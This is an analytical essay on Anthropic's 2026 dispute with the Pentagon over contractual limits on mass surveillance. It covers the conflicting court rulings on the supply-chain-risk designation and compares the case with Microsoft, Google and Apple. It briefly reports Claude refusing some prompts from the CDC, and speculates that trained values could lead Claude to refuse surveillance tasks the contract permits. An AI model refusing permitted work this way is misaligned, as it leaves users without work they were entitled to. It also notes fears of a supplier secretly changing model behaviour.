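The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He declared that in a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, an officer in the middle of an operation could have had to wait for a private executive's answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar point about the uncertainty that a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". (He is a senior fellow at the America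 First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.)

The argument should also appeal to people who dislike this government. Suppose a software company's owners sympathise with armed militias and forbid the police to use its product to investigate those militias. Anyone whose only defence of Anthropic is that companies may set whatever limits they like has to defend that company too.

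Anthropic had at most temporary leverage, not a veto. Claude was already built into military systems, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove it, but Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from.

The larger difficulty with the word "lawful" is that officials usually decide for themselves what the law allows, sometimes in secret, and judges may not rule on it until years later. Police had used geofence warrants for ten years before the Supreme Court ruled on them, and agencies still buy location data without a clear ruling on whether they may. A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause therefore agrees in advance to whatever officials think the law permits, even if their interpretation later changes.

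### The case for letting a company refuse

The dispute is mainly about whether a company may set conditions when it sells to the government. Hardly anyone denied that a company may decline to sell, though Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was the exception. Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was equally free to choose another supplier.

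Software licences commonly include conditions on use. Part of the case for these conditions is that it would be unfair to hold a supplier responsible for uses it had no right to forbid.

A legal version of the case relies on free speech. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with other organisations, argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. The argument would strongly protect companies from officials who want to punish them for a safeguard. But a company could also use it to resist a law that required safeguards, so a broad version might make it harder for legislatures to set the limits.

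A company's limits also depend on what its executives care about and what its customers will accept. Anthropic's prohibition covered the mass surveillance of Americans but did not protect people in Canada or Kenya, for whom being watched is no less of a burden. Even Americans could not have relied on it for long, because a company can drop a restriction whenever it likes.

### The case for legislation

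EFF supported Anthropic in court, but it objects to leaving people's privacy to negotiations between a company and the government. It can consistently defend a company's right to refuse while believing that people's privacy shouldn't depend on that refusal.

The people whose privacy is at stake aren't parties to the contract, can't enforce it and may never see it. They can be missing from the court case too. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend one of the designations, it compared the military's need for AI during a conflict with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison did not include the Americans whom an agency might watch.

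A statute could set limits that don't depend on anyone's contract. It would also bind every agency and supplier, so an agency refused by one company couldn't go to a competitor, and a company that wanted limits wouldn't lose business by asking for them.

Legislatures may fail to set limits on surveillance. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. A company that has three days to sign a contract can't wait for Congress to decide. Legislators can also permit too much surveillance, and technology companies spend heavily on lobbying them.

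Anthropic's complaint that the law is outdated best supports a stopgap. If Congress hasn't considered what AI does to surveillance, a supplier has some reason to hold back until it does. That reason would be much weaker if Congress openly debated and authorised the practice. Anthropic could still decline to take part as a matter of conscience, but it could no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law.

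### A limit that Anthropic could not enforce

Anthropic's contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but the company had no technical way to prevent it. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A defender of value-neutrality could say that the tool was the same with or without the clause, and that the parties were arguing about a rule for its user.

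The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude itself. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin discusses one such incident, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

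Anthropic also trains Claude on a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, told the court that its principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". This value is part of Claude's design and could lead it to refuse a surveillance task that the contract allows, and deleting the clause would not have changed that training.

The government's lawyers said that even if the Pentagon had the contractual rights it wanted, it would worry that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery. Lin concluded that Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment simply by signing. She also noted that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Katsas answered that the military can't rely on systems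 "trapped in amber", because it needs new versions and Anthropic decides how to train them.

Both judges have a point. Testing should reveal a model that openly refuses common tasks, but no test can cover every task. That limit applies to any supplier's model, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but that description also applies to any model that replaces Claude.

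For the public, a limit on surveillance written into a contract has an advantage over one trained into a model. If someone publishes the contract, people can read the limit and argue about whether it is too strict or too loose. A tendency produced by training is harder to find, even for the company that trained the model.

### What the two courts decided

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress gave the appeals court in Washington sole power to review decisions under one of the statutes Hegseth used.

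| | District court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
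| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. Lin also ruled against Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which went far beyond what section 3252 allows. The appeals court upheld only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, including contractors' work for the Pentagon.

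Katsas read the 2018 law broadly. In his view, to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. He didn't doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view the law was never meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (The Clearinghouse's case summary has her arguing that Anthropic *did* meet the definition, which is the reverse of her position. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) confirms that she found no authority for the exclusion in the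 statute, and so didn't reach the question of free speech.)

The wording gives the majority some support, because the 2018 law refers to "any person" while section 3252 refers to "an adversary". But the majority's definitions are very broad. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that an openly stated licence term could count as a security risk under them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress had different threats in mind.

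As a safeguard, the statute requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority asked little of Hegseth on this point, accepting that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude separately.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

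### Whose reasons matter

Each court considered the motives of a different party.

Lin and Katsas both asked why the government had acted, because officials may not punish a company for its speech. Lin relied heavily on a four-page memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it, and that the Pentagon acted only when contract negotiations failed.

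The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, since he demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term and not that it keep quiet. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view, as does the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which did nothing to make military systems more reliable.

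*Anthropic's* motives came into question because of how a supply chain risk is defined. Katsas's reasoning here resembles the argument from effects. Anthropic's restrictions affected what the military could do with Claude, even if its intentions were good.

The effects of a company's decision give other people a claim to argue about it, but those effects alone don't entitle an official to penalize the company for it. The company's intentions matter a good deal in deciding whether to treat it like a saboteur, even though they are a poor guide to whether its decision shifts power.

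### Are selling and refusing equally political?

After Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, said it was "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". The statement implies that selling is normal and that only refusing is political.

Selling without limits and refusing to sell can both count as political choices under the earlier test, because either can shift power, the company could have chosen differently, and people can reasonably object. An "any lawful use" clause gives the customer every power the product offers within the law, even though it looks neutral because it treats all lawful uses alike. A company that signs one has chosen that outcome when it could have asked for different terms.

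A company's choice to supply an agency with a surveillance product and its choice to refuse must be equally political in one respect. Either way, the power at stake is the difference between what the agency can do with the product and what it can do without it. Both choices matter a great deal if nobody else can supply an equivalent, but not much if a rival can do so within a month.

When a company refuses to sell an agency a surveillance tool, the agency knows about it and can buy elsewhere, complain in public or ask Congress for a new law. The people an agency watches with an unrestricted tool usually don't know, so they can do none of these things. A refusal is also easier to undo, because the company can agree to a sale later but can't make an agency forget what it has learned. These differences are a reason for more outside scrutiny of unrestricted sales than of refusals, but not a decisive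 one, because a refusal can also harm people who have no chance to object, such as those killed in an attack that the tool would have helped prevent.

Anthropic wanted to sell to the military on two conditions, and the appeals ruling seems to discourage that choice most. A company that accepts every lawful use avoids this conflict, and one with no interest in military work loses little if it is excluded, but a company that sells to the military on conditions could lose that business. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

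### Microsoft, Google and Apple

Three disputes from 2025 tested private limits in different ways.

In August of that year, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians of any nationality. In September, the company said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit in Israel's defence ministry was using.

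Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could enforce its limit, because it ran the service on its own computers. But it learned of the breach from journalists, since it said it respected customers' privacy and hadn't looked at the stored content. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may well have continued after Microsoft ended its part. Microsoft kept working with the Israeli military on other things, which shows that a company can withdraw from one use without abandoning a customer.

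Google moved in the opposite direction. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, it promised not to build AI for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 it removed that promise, along with one about weapons, and substituted a more general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments to that end. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as the first model. The Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic over the same platform.

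Google's reason deserves some weight, since a democracy may be worse off if its best engineers refuse to help it. But the people the old promise protected had no say in its removal, and no court could have made Google keep it. EFF objects to a similar situation, although Google did not even have to negotiate.

Apple's dispute with the British government should concern supporters of legislation. Parliament had already given ministers the power to decide in the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which lets them order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. In early 2025 the government reportedly used the act to demand access to encrypted backups that Apple couldn't read, including those of users outside Britain. Apple refused to build a way in. In February it instead withdrew the optional encryption from Britain, a choice as political as making it the default would have been, and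 British customers ended up with less protection than before.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October newspapers were reporting a new order, this time limited to British users' data. The law bars a company from revealing that it has received such an order, and the government doesn't confirm or deny that one exists. Voters could argue about the Act when Parliament debated it, but they had to rely on leaks to learn how ministers were using it.
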